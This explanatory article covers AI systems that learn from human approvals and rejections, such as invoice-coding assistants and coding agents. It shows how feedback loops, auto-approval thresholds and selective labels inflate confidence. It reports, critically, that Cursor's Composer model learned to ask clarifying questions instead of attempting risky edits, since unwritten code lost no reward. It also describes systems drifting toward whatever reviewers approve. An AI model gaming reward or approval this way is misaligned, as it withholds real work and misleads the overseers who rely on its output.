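# Learning from human approve and reject decisions: how feedback loops shift an AI system's confidence toward what reviewers already accept

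## What a system that learns from approvals and rejections does

Many AI systems make proposals for a person to approve or reject, such as the next line of a program, a command to run, or the account an expense belongs in. Some of them also keep these decisions, called verdicts, and learn from them, so what people accepted last month affects what the system proposes this month and how confident it is. That confidence also affects which proposals reach a person and how closely that person looks at them. It therefore influences the next verdicts, and past approvals can lead to new ones that seem to confirm them.

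The code editor Cursor displays a guess at the programmer's next edit only when its model is confident enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training that model on which guesses people accept. Software agents that ask permission can learn the same way. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a research coding agent built to ask less often about changes of a kind the developer keeps approving. In accounting, when a person posts a supplier's bill that the software has partly filled in, the result goes back to the model to improve later predictions, according to Sage Intacct's *About AP Automation*.

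### One invoice round the loop

One example is an assistant that assigns suppliers' invoices to accounting codes. A heating firm bills a company £4,800 for replacing its office boiler. If the cost goes under "Repairs and maintenance", the full amount reduces this year's profit. If it goes under "Building equipment", the company records the boiler as an asset and spreads the cost over the boiler's working life. A clerk reviews the assistant's work, and an auditor may look at the invoice months later.

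The assistant reads the invoice and proposes "Repairs and maintenance" with a confidence score of, say, 0.82. It uses this score to decide whether to show the proposal, ask about it or act on it. The score depends partly on the invoice itself (the supplier's trade, the wording, the amount) and partly on the clerk's eleven earlier approvals of "Repairs and maintenance" for this supplier. A history signal is an input computed from past verdicts on similar proposals. In Hedwig, the small statistical model that decides when to ask the developer takes 13 inputs, including explicit history signals such as the counts of earlier approvals and denials.

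The system then compares the score with a threshold, a level above which it treats a proposal differently. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with two thresholds, in which the system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. Carrying out a proposal without a human verdict because its score is high enough is called auto-approval. Suppose the invoice assistant auto-approves anything that scores above 0.95. The boiler invoice scored 0.82, so it goes to the clerk.

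Commercial products draw these lines in different places. Ramp's guide for administrators describes one setting that marks low-risk, confidently coded expenses as ready and another that sends ready items to the customer's ledger every night. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* explains that QuickBooks groups the transactions it is very confident about and lets the user post them all with one click. That click approves every item in the group, including any the user hasn't read.

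A clerk who approves a boiler invoice gives the system a simple yes, but reviewers can also give it more information. Mirek Riedewald, who works with the invoice-coding vendor PredictAP, points out in *Learning from Accountants* (2026) that a correction supplies the better answer, and that a long pause over one field is a weak sign of doubt. A lack of feedback is harder to interpret. *PEAM* (2026), which presents an agent for configuring a phone's network settings, counts it as a rejection, but a designer could just as easily count it as consent, which would move the score in the opposite direction.

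Then the assistant stores the invoice, the code and the clerk's decision, and updates. Sage Intacct's model retrains every 24 hours and learns only from bills that someone has posted or submitted for approval, according to the company's *Best practices to train AI for smarter automation*. When the heating firm replaces a second boiler next month, the history signal includes twelve approvals instead of eleven, and the score rises slightly, perhaps to 0.84. After enough more approvals, the score passes 0.95 and the clerk stops seeing these invoices.

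### Verdicts and outcomes

The new boiler will heat the office for fifteen years, so it is an asset, and "Repairs and maintenance" was the wrong code. The clerk missed the error and approved the proposal. The verdict was therefore at odds with the outcome, meaning whether the proposal was in fact right or did good. The auditor may find the error in the spring, or never, but the loop just described has no step that reports it to the assistant.

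Wherever people review machine output, they can approve something that turns out badly. A lender approves an application and the borrower defaults two years later, or a developer approves an edit that contains a bug. When Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, the most common worry, named by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. An agent that learns from approvals will treat every one of these bad edits as a success.

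The distinction matters most when evaluating a confidence score. The usual test is calibration, the match between a score and a frequency, so 90% of the proposals scored 0.9 should turn out as predicted. One problem, Riedewald notes, is that the 90% refers to "comparable" invoices, and nobody has a firm definition of comparable. The result also depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Suppose the assistant scores 100 proposals at 0.9, and the clerk approves 90 and rejects 10. A careful check then shows that all 10 rejections were right but 15 of the approved proposals were wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the clerk's verdict, but 15 points too high as a forecast of the right code, since only 75 of the proposals were correct.

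Vendors do not always distinguish correct coding from coding that customers leave unchanged. Ramp's *The end of manual accounting* advertises "98% accuracy" for transactions that its software considers ready to sync to the ledger. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of those transactions that were synced without subsequent changes. The figure may well reflect good coding, but it would also count a miscoded boiler as accurate if nobody noticed the error. Intuit's wording is more exact, since it describes confidence that the user would be able to post the transaction with the suggested details.

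A company has to check outcomes directly to learn about them. The simplest way is to pick cases at random, whatever their confidence score, and check them carefully. Repeating this audit would also reveal drift, a growing gap between the confidence score and the rate at which proposals are right.

### Why builders want this kind of learning

Approvals and rejections are easy to collect in large numbers. Cursor's completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers contrast the resulting record of accepted and rejected suggestions with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paying people to label examples. In invoice coding, Riedewald describes the feedback as taking almost no extra work, because the accountant would have made the correction anyway.

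Verdicts also come from people using the system in real work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well for training but has much more trouble simulating the programmer. Learning from actual users removes the error that comes from simulating them.

The last benefit is that reviewers no longer have to answer the same question every day. According to Ramp, an average business manually codes more than 320 transactions a month. Of the 21 engineers in the Hedwig survey, 11 wanted their agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Static instructions can help, but people often discover how much supervision they want only after working with a system for a while.

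Some evidence suggests that learning from past decisions matches what a person wants better than written rules do. Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer, replayed three times, and then had it carry out 11 write operations. It stopped to ask about six, including all four that a language model judged this developer would want to see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same preferences as written rules and asked about two of the four. With a permissive developer, Claude Code did better, asking no unnecessary questions while Hedwig asked four. The test was very small, used made-up developers, and measured agreement with a reviewer's preferences, not the quality of the code that went through without a question.

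### How the loop can mislead

An approve or reject decision depends on the reviewer as well as the proposal. Stanford GSB reports that in a study of accountants by Choi and Xie, junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept AI output at face value, even when the software flagged it as uncertain. One reviewer might therefore approve a miscoded boiler that another would reject. The display can also influence the decision through anchoring, in which a visible score or suggestion pulls the reviewer's judgement towards it.

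Once the system's confidence in boiler invoices passes 0.95, the clerk no longer sees them, so they get no verdict. The company is left with selective labels, meaning data in which an outcome is known only if an earlier decision allowed it to be observed.

Each approval makes later approvals more likely. Approving the twelfth boiler invoice raises the score the clerk sees beside the thirteenth, even though nobody has learned anything new about boilers. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a similar loop, in which the more confident a model is, the more people repeat its own report back to it, without adding any evidence.

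Reviewers also change through habituation, paying less attention to a request after they have seen and approved it many times. After a few hundred correct proposals, a clerk may start to glance at them instead of reading them.

The system can also learn to propose whatever reviewers approve. Training methods often give a model a reward, a number that training tries to increase. If approval earns the reward, training reinforces any behavior that wins approval, including avoiding hard cases. For example, Cursor's Composer model at one stage learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written.

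These effects can bring the system to a stable point, a state, good or bad, that retraining doesn't change. For example, an assistant has reached a stable point if it always codes boilers as repairs and the clerk always agrees.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to list ways in which machine-learning software becomes expensive to maintain. One is that live systems that update over time often influence their own behaviour, which makes it hard for engineers to predict what a model will do before they release it. The paper describes two forms of this feedback. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as the invoice assistant does when its threshold decides which invoices the clerk will see. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world.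 For example, if one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, a change to either alters the clicks the other learns from.

Accounting software could easily contain a hidden feedback loop too. Sage Intacct includes a detector for bills that depart from expected patterns. If a company has miscoded boilers as repairs for years, such a detector might well flag the first one coded correctly.

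Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to what a model does, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. They also warned that a threshold set by hand, like the 0.95 above, may stop being valid once the model has updated. They recommended comparing the distributions of predicted and observed labels, which they called a useful but far from complete diagnostic. This check works less well in the invoice loop, where the observed labels are the codes the clerk let through, so it would show no problem with the boilers. The paper does not measure either kind of loop. The engineers worried mainly about gradual change, which is hard to notice, particularly in models that update infrequently.

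### When repeating the past is the purpose

A system can be right to reproduce old decisions, and in accounting that is often its job. International standards require a company to apply its accounting policies consistently to similar transactions, and IFRS Community's *Accounting Policies* explains that a company may change a policy voluntarily only if the change makes its financial statements more relevant and reliable. An assistant that coded the same monthly water bill three different ways would be doing its job badly, even if each way were defensible.

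Yet the standard that governs accounting policies, summarised in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (2026), also requires companies to correct material errors from earlier periods, normally by restating the old figures. One miscoded boiler would rarely be material, but a feedback loop that repeats the mistake on every boiler in a property company could produce a material error.

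How reliably a clerk's approval shows that a code is right depends on what makes the code right. When a company chooses which department bears the cost of client dinners, the answer is mostly its own settled practice, so the clerk's verdict comes close to deciding it. Whether a boiler is an asset depends on a standard that the clerk did not write and can misapply. The assistant receives both kinds of decision as a run of approvals, so it can't tell them apart from the approvals alone.

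An early example comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program in the 1970s to do the first screening of applicants. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, the program was modified until, by 1979, it matched the selection panel's gradings 90 to 95% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that the school took this agreement as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and that by 1982 the program screened every application.

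It had also copied the flaws in the panel's judgement. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and women lost three on average. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program did not retrain on its own results, so the feedback loop was incomplete, but copying the assessors' decisions was enough to reproduce their bias. Franglen had tested the program against those decisions, so it scored better when it matched the assessors' prejudice. After 1982 assessors no longer made the first decisions, so there were no new verdicts to check it against. The correction came from outside the system, after two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the school accepted the commission's findings and revised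 its admissions procedures.

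## How verdicts become a confidence score

St George's adjusted its program until the results matched the selection panel's decisions, and only then began using it. An assistant that keeps learning during use needs a rule for turning each new approval or rejection into a change in its confidence score. The simplest rules count verdicts. More complex ones combine the counts with other information, or compare one person's choices with other people's. All of them fit the score to verdicts, so the score predicts what a reviewer will approve, whether or not the reviewer is right.

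### Counting approvals and rejections

Suppose the clerk has approved a code a times for one supplier and rejected it b times. The obvious score is the share approved:

a / (a + b)

A single approval then gives a score of 1, which is complete certainty on the strength of one invoice. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection:

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

A new supplier now starts at 0.5, and the first approval raises it to 0.67. The two extra verdicts come from a uniform prior, the assumption that every approval rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any verdicts arrive. Combining that assumption with the counts gives a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each approval rate is. The formula gives the average of that distribution.

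After the clerk's eleven approvals of "Repairs and maintenance" for the heating firm, this rule gives 12/13, or 0.92. (The assistant's actual score of 0.82 was lower because it also used the invoice's wording and amount.) A twelfth approval would add only half a percentage point, but a rejection would lower the score to 0.86. If the score is p after n verdicts, an approval raises it by (1 − p)/(n + 3) and a rejection lowers it by p/(n + 3). When the score is high, a rejection therefore changes it much more than an approval does, and every verdict has less effect as the record grows. With a threshold of 0.95, a supplier with no rejections passes on the nineteenth approval, and each rejection means nineteen more approvals are needed.

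The curve also gets narrower as verdicts accumulate. Its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/(n + 3), so a hundred times as many verdicts make the curve about ten times narrower. If the clerk approves 90% of proposals, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points after 10 verdicts, 3 points after 100 and 1 point after 1,000.

A cautious designer can use the bottom of the plausible range instead of the average. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this for high-stakes decisions about which AI agents to trust. It uses the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for a proportion. With this bound, a supplier would need 73 approvals in a row to score above 0.95.

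| Approvals | Rejections | Share approved | With a uniform prior | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The software company SAP uses a version of the counting rule in production. Some of its coding agents share a store of questions and answers, which people and agents can vote up or down. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) gives the feedback part of each entry's trust score as (vR + mC)/(v + m), where v is the number of votes, R is the share of upvotes, C is a starting estimate, and m is the number of votes the starting estimate counts as. Setting C to 0.5 and m to 2 gives the rule above. A larger m makes the score change more slowly,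 so raising m to 20 would give only 0.68 for eleven upvotes out of eleven. SAP's developers have not yet calibrated the score against success on later tasks, and they warn that agents may use a wrong entry for some time before enough people vote it down.

Older verdicts can also count for less. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, discounts older evidence, which keeps every score below 11/12, or about 0.92, however long the good record. An invoice assistant with that cap could never reach 0.95. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a score moves back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.92 would fall to 0.71 after 30 days without new evidence.

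What to count matters more than any of these refinements. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a security protocol for agents, compares the average of a beta distribution with a threshold such as 0.98, but it counts any operation that broke no rule as a success. The trust scores in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* change only when an external check has settled whether an agent was correct. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust in AI, counts a person's acceptances and rejections to estimate how much that person trusts the system, which seems a natural use of them. The invoice assistant instead treats the same kind of count as a measure of how good its own proposals are.

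### Hedwig and online logistic regression

A count for one supplier is no help with a new supplier, and it ignores everything else on the invoice. Logistic regression can use several inputs at once. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The online version adjusts the weights after every verdict. If y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, each weight changes by

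η(y − p)x

where x is the value of the input and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weights therefore move most when the verdict is a surprise.

The boiler invoice scored 0.82, so z is 1.52. Suppose the system measures past approvals in tens, so that eleven approvals enter as 1.1, and that this input has a weight of 1.0 and η is 0.1. When the clerk approves, the weight on past approvals rises to 1.02 and the constant term rises by 0.018. The next boiler invoice has twelve past approvals instead of eleven, so z rises to 1.66 and the score to 0.84. The approval raises the score both by increasing the count, which accounts for about 70% of the rise in z, and by adjusting the weights, which accounts for the rest. If the clerk had rejected the proposal, the score would have fallen to about 0.79, and further if the system also had an input for past rejections.

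Hedwig, the research coding agent introduced earlier, decides when to consult the developer in this way. Shukla and colleagues name eight of its 13 inputs:

- the size of the edit
- how much of the program it could affect
- how risky that type of change is
- earlier approvals
- earlier denials
- whether the edit touches security
- past failures in testing
- the language model's own stated confidence

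The initial weights come from artificial examples that express the designers' judgement, and they change after each of the developer's decisions. Hedwig stores separate weights for each code repository. The language model that writes the code never receives the scores or the weights.

The score puts each proposed action into one of three bands. Above 0.90, Hedwig goes ahead and mentions the action only in a summary at the end of the session. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it also goes ahead, but adds a line so that the developer can inspect the change afterwards. It stops to ask only when the score is below 0.20. If the score were an accurate probability of approval, Hedwig would go ahead with an edit scored 0.25 even though the developer would reject such edits three times out of four. However, fixed rules, such as a ban on editing production settings, take priority over the score, some plans need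 approval before any editing starts, and Hedwig checks changes against the project's tests.

Approvals make Hedwig less likely to check with the developer. In one example, five approvals on a file of utility code reduce scrutiny of that file in later sessions, while three denials on a file that defines a public interface lead to closer scrutiny. If the overall approval rate reaches 90%, Hedwig also infers that the developer wants fewer interruptions and stops asking for approval of low-risk plans.

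A developer can remove a topic, such as public interfaces, from the trusted list with one command. Hedwig then prompts the developer about every future change of that kind, no matter how many they have approved before. The other stored preferences stay the same. The feature is useful, but the developer has to notice a reason to use it.

There is little evidence that the learning works. The small test described earlier replayed 20 invented decisions three times, updating the weights 60 times. Replaying examples is a normal way to train a classifier, but it adds no evidence. With the counting rule, 19 approvals and one denial give a standard deviation of 6 points, and entering them three times would halve it to 3 even though no one had made another decision. Claude Code, the comparison system, began without any decision history. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition once, on two routine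 programming tasks, and have not yet run a study with real users.

According to the paper, a positive change in a weight makes Hedwig more willing to act without asking. Yet the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the invented cautious developer, who rejects such changes, and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one, who accepts them, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The sign may be described the wrong way round in the paper, or there may have been too few decisions to separate the effects of different inputs. Either way, it would be unwise to treat these weights as a reliable account of what a developer wants.

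### Predicting what a person will permit

Another approach is to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and other people's. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to personal data. An assistant booking a flight might need a traveller's passport number, home address and calendar, and asking about each one would soon become tiresome. The researchers gave about 200 people a series of imagined tasks. For each piece of data, participants could tell the assistant to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

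The predictor gives a language model a description of the person and a list of their past decisions. It adds recommendations from collaborative filtering, which finds people who made similar choices. The combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of the person's choices and 77.7% with a history of one to four tasks.

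Participants chose to share in 69% of the decisions, so a program that always predicted "share" would have done slightly better than the predictor did without any history. Each person's history made the predictor useful. It worked best for people with steady habits. One participant shared freely in some areas of life and usually refused in others, and for that person the predictor was right only 49% of the time.

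Wu and colleagues scored the predictor against participants' answers of "always share" and "never share", excluding cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. The 94.4% accuracy therefore measures how often the predictor matched what people said they wanted, not whether the assistant needed the data.

The same study shows how much those can differ. The researchers deliberately included some data the task didn't require. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared more than a task needed. If a predictor learned from these choices and repeated them, this scoring method would count every repetition as correct.

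### Approval and correctness

How far an approval rate is from the rate of correct proposals depends on how well reviewers can tell right from wrong. Let π be the share of proposals that are right, s the rate at which reviewers approve right ones, and f the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Then

approval rate = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose the invoice assistant proposes the right code 80% of the time, and the clerk approves 98% of the right codes and 60% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.904.

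| Out of 1,000 proposals | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right code | 784 | 16 |
| Wrong code | 120 | 80 |

After 1,000 verdicts, the counting rule would put the approval rate at about 90.4%, plus or minus roughly two points, though only 80% of the codes are correct. After 100,000 verdicts, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.2 points, but the score would still overstate correctness by 10.4 points. A score of 0.90 is calibrated to approval but overstates the chance that a code is correct. The clerk's record would also pass the 90% mark at which Hedwig assumes that someone wants fewer interruptions.

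The approval rate minus π equals f(1 − π) − (1 − s)π, which is the share of all proposals that are wrong but approved minus the share that are right but rejected. This difference can be negative. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, but a strict clerk approves only 85% of right codes and 10% of wrong ones, the approval rate is 77.5% and the score will be too low.

A company can't tell from the approval rate alone which situation it is in. With s at 0.98, an approval rate of 90.4% could come from an assistant that is right 90% of the time and a clerk who approves about a fifth of its errors, or from an assistant that is right 5% of the time and a clerk who approves nine-tenths of its errors. Changes in quality are also hard to see. If the share of right codes in the original example fell from 80% to 70%, the approval rate would fall by only 3.8 points.

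An average can also hide a type of mistake that reviewers nearly always miss. The clerk might easily notice a boiler coded as stationery but not one coded as repairs. If the assistant codes every boiler as repairs, π is zero for boilers and the approval rate is f. If the clerk almost never spots this error, the assistant will get a very high score on invoices it always gets wrong.

If a reviewer approves everything, s and f are both 1, and the approval rate is 100% whatever the quality of the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than its official policy states. It recommends giving reviewers some materially wrong proposals, blocked from taking effect, to see whether anyone catches them, which would measure f directly.

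### When approval is the right target

Some proposals are right because the reviewer approves them. For example, if a team decides its reports should use short headings, a heading the team approves is a good one. In the formula, s is then 1 and f is 0 by definition, so the approval rate equals π and more approvals mean more success. The same is true of the tone of a person's letters, provided the reviewer is the person entitled to decide it.

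Reviewers can later discover that some verdicts were mistaken. For example, a clerk who approves coding a boiler as a repair can check the accounting standard and find that the code was wrong. A reviewer who approves short headings may later prefer long ones, but that doesn't make the earlier approval an error. For facts, money and safety, approval is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters. It can be a good proxy when reviewers are careful and have the information they need.

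Many decisions involve both preference and fact. A developer's past verdicts are good evidence of whether they want Hedwig to ask before editing a file, but whether the edit contains a bug is a matter of fact. Likewise, people are entitled to decide how comfortable they are sharing their address, but they can be wrong about whether a booking requires it. In both cases, the system records a single yes without recording which question it answered.

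Even when approval is the right target, it may be right for only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The chatbot should remember this for that user, but it shouldn't start giving everyone vegan recipes. The researchers used a language model to sort critical feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to every user who asked the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

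Their main finding supports learning from users. They asked language models to revise answers that users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. The larger of two models resolved 89% of the problems in real conversations with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. Users evidently supplied information that the models could not infer on their own. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because an automated judge decided whether each problem was resolved, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations.

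Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of complaints improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such mixed results to how researchers evaluate answers. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed a real user's problem, an automated judge preferred that answer between 34% and 54% of the time. If they are right, earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback. But their experiments used complaints and left out praise, so they support learning from people's explanations of what went wrong more than they support counting approvals.

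Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it, and some did so to encourage it to go further. A designer who cares about safety wouldn't want the model to learn from that kind of approval.

### Silence and continued work

People rarely say that they are satisfied, so designers are tempted to infer approval of the last proposal when a user moves on to the next task or leaves an entry unchanged. This implied approval may only mean that the user hasn't looked yet.

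*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) shows how much can depend on this inference. The team, which develops the Qwen language models, used a language model to label senior software engineers' replies to a coding assistant in a dataset of more than 125,000 sessions. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. From the same replies, a system would calculate an approval rate of about 15% if it ignored the neutral ones and about 80% if it counted them as approvals.

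The paper treats continued work in more than one way. It suggests that users tend to go straight to their next request when the assistant has done well, and it gives accepting a result and adding a new requirement as an example of implicit approval. Under its stricter labelling instructions, carrying on with the work is not the same as endorsing the assistant, and the labelling model must choose neutral when in doubt. The stricter rule seems safer. Engineers may carry on because the code works, because they plan to test it later, or because they have given up on that part and will write it themselves.

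Even an explicit yes can apply to a plan rather than the finished work. Several replies that the Qwen Team lists as positive, such as "do it", give permission to carry out a plan. They came before the assistant had written the code, so they can't be evidence that the code was good. A system that stores them as approvals of the finished edit attaches the verdict to the wrong proposal.

Software also makes mistakes when it sorts replies. Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each reply in a set of conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Its labels matched those of human annotators 55% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but any wrong label enters the history signal as if it were the user's own decision.

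Keeping work also implies approval. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Developers kept 65.0% of what the agent produced when it wrote practically all of the code they saved to the project, a style known as vibe coding, and 55.9% when they wrote the code together with the agent. An assistant that learned from kept code would therefore rate its work more highly when vibe coding.

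Developers kept more of the vibe-coded work, but a security scan found that it introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per saved line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept more of it because it suited their needs better or because they examined it less closely. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, since developers chose how to work and may have vibe coded different kinds of projects. It does show that people can keep a larger share of the code even when it is less secure.

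Accounting software can produce implied approvals in bulk. Suppose the clerk from the earlier example starts posting invoices in groups with a single click and reads only 40% of them. The clerk still approves 90.4% of the invoices they read, and approves all of the others. The recorded approval rate rises to 0.40 × 90.4% + 60%, or 96.2%. If the score follows the approval rate, it passes the assistant's 0.95 threshold and the clerk stops seeing these invoices, even though the assistant still gets one code in five wrong.

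## Cases that never get a verdict or an outcome

The assistant gets no more verdicts on invoices that the clerk no longer sees. Lenders and courts have long had a similar problem. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge releases that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the people with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether a predictive model would do better than the judge.

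Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. If the lender had accepted all 1,000, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if everyone it rejected would have repaid, to 43%, if none of them would have. The range would be the same for a million applicants in the same proportions, because the lender would still see outcomes only for the people it accepted.

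A model trained on the borrowers has the same gap. The lender wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for an applicant with recorded features X. The data instead give P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance for applicants with those features whom the lender accepted (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

These two probabilities are equal if the recorded features explain the lender's decisions, apart from chance, and if every kind of applicant is sometimes approved. Statisticians call the first condition "missing at random" and the second "positivity" or "overlap". A fixed threshold breaks the second condition by design. For example, the clerk gives verdicts only on codes that score high enough for the assistant to propose, but not above 0.95.

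Some datasets hide missing verdicts or outcomes by replacing them with a convenient assumption. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe medical datasets that list untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, a model trained on those records may recommend fewer tests for women, which makes the undertesting worse. Ramp's accuracy figure similarly counts unchanged codes as correct.

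### Why accepted cases inspire confidence

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth tried to explain why people, including experts, are very confident in judgements that research has found to be poor. Part of their explanation, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), is that people mostly see the outcomes of the cases they accept. An employer can watch how new staff perform but cannot find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

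The results can look good even if the employer has no skill at choosing. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and the employer picks 20 at random. About 14 of them will do well. If training helps three of the other six do well too, the employer sees a success rate of 85%. Of the 80 people turned away, about 56 would also have done well, but the employer never learns this. An employer with a little skill who hires only the few most promising applicants will see an even higher success rate.

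Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way. The model does not show how often this happens.

They also describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will leave good tips. He gives those customers better service, they tip well, and his belief seems correct. He could test it by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgement is good, though, the experiment will cost him money.

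A company that judges auto-approval by how few complaints it gets has much the same problem as the employer. If most codes are right anyway, complaints will be rare whether or not the assistant can tell good codes from bad ones.

### The hot stove effect

Rejections can also leave an error that nobody corrects. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People and organisations tend to repeat what has gone well, so they keep choosing an option they overrate and discover the mistake, but they stop choosing one they underrate and never learn that it was better than it looked.

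Suppose the assistant begins by proposing "Building equipment" for new boilers, which is correct, and a clerk who is unsure of the rules approves it 70% of the time. The assistant gives each pattern, meaning a pairing of a type of invoice with a code, a trial of four proposals. It drops the pattern if the clerk approves at most one of them. The chance that it drops the correct code for boilers is

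0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0081 + 0.0756 ≈ 0.084

or 8.4%. An assistant with 200 such patterns would lose about 17 of them, and it would get no later verdicts showing that the clerk would usually have approved them. A clerk who types in the right code after a rejection can bring a pattern back, but a clerk who can only approve or reject cannot.

A longer trial loses fewer good patterns:

| How often the clerk would approve the pattern | Chance of losing it with at most 1 approval in 4 | Chance of losing it with at most 3 approvals in 10 |
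|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 65.2% | 65.0% |

The longer trial removes about as many of the worst patterns, but the clerk has to reject an average of seven proposals from each instead of 2.8. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in general terms. Learning more slowly or less precisely protects good options that start badly, but also makes people more likely to persist with poor ones.

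Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a bad first impression makes someone try an option less often rather than abandon it. In one example, a learner tries an option twice. Its payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of the estimates are below zero. The learners read every payoff correctly, but the bias arises because the first two payoffs make up two-thirds of the final average after a bad start and only a sixth after a good one.

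Auto-approval reverses this pattern, because the clerk keeps checking low-scoring proposals but stops checking high-scoring ones. Denrell's theorem also applies here, and the estimates come out too high. Swapping the two sample sizes in the example changes the bias from −0.141 to +0.141.

Under the counting rule from the previous section, nineteen approvals in a row raise a supplier's score above 0.95. If the clerk would approve 90% of a supplier's proposals in the long run, there is still a 13.5% chance that the clerk approves the first nineteen. The score then stays above 0.95, since no later rejection can lower it.

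Such errors can cancel out on average. Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner, who starts with the right prior and weighs the evidence correctly, has no average bias even when early results determine how much more evidence arrives. If suppliers' approval rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes, those with nineteen straight approvals would have an average rate of 0.95. But 36% of them would have a rate below 0.95, and 12% below 0.90. Further review would gradually identify these suppliers, but they are now approved automatically without review.

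### A model that trains only on the people it accepts

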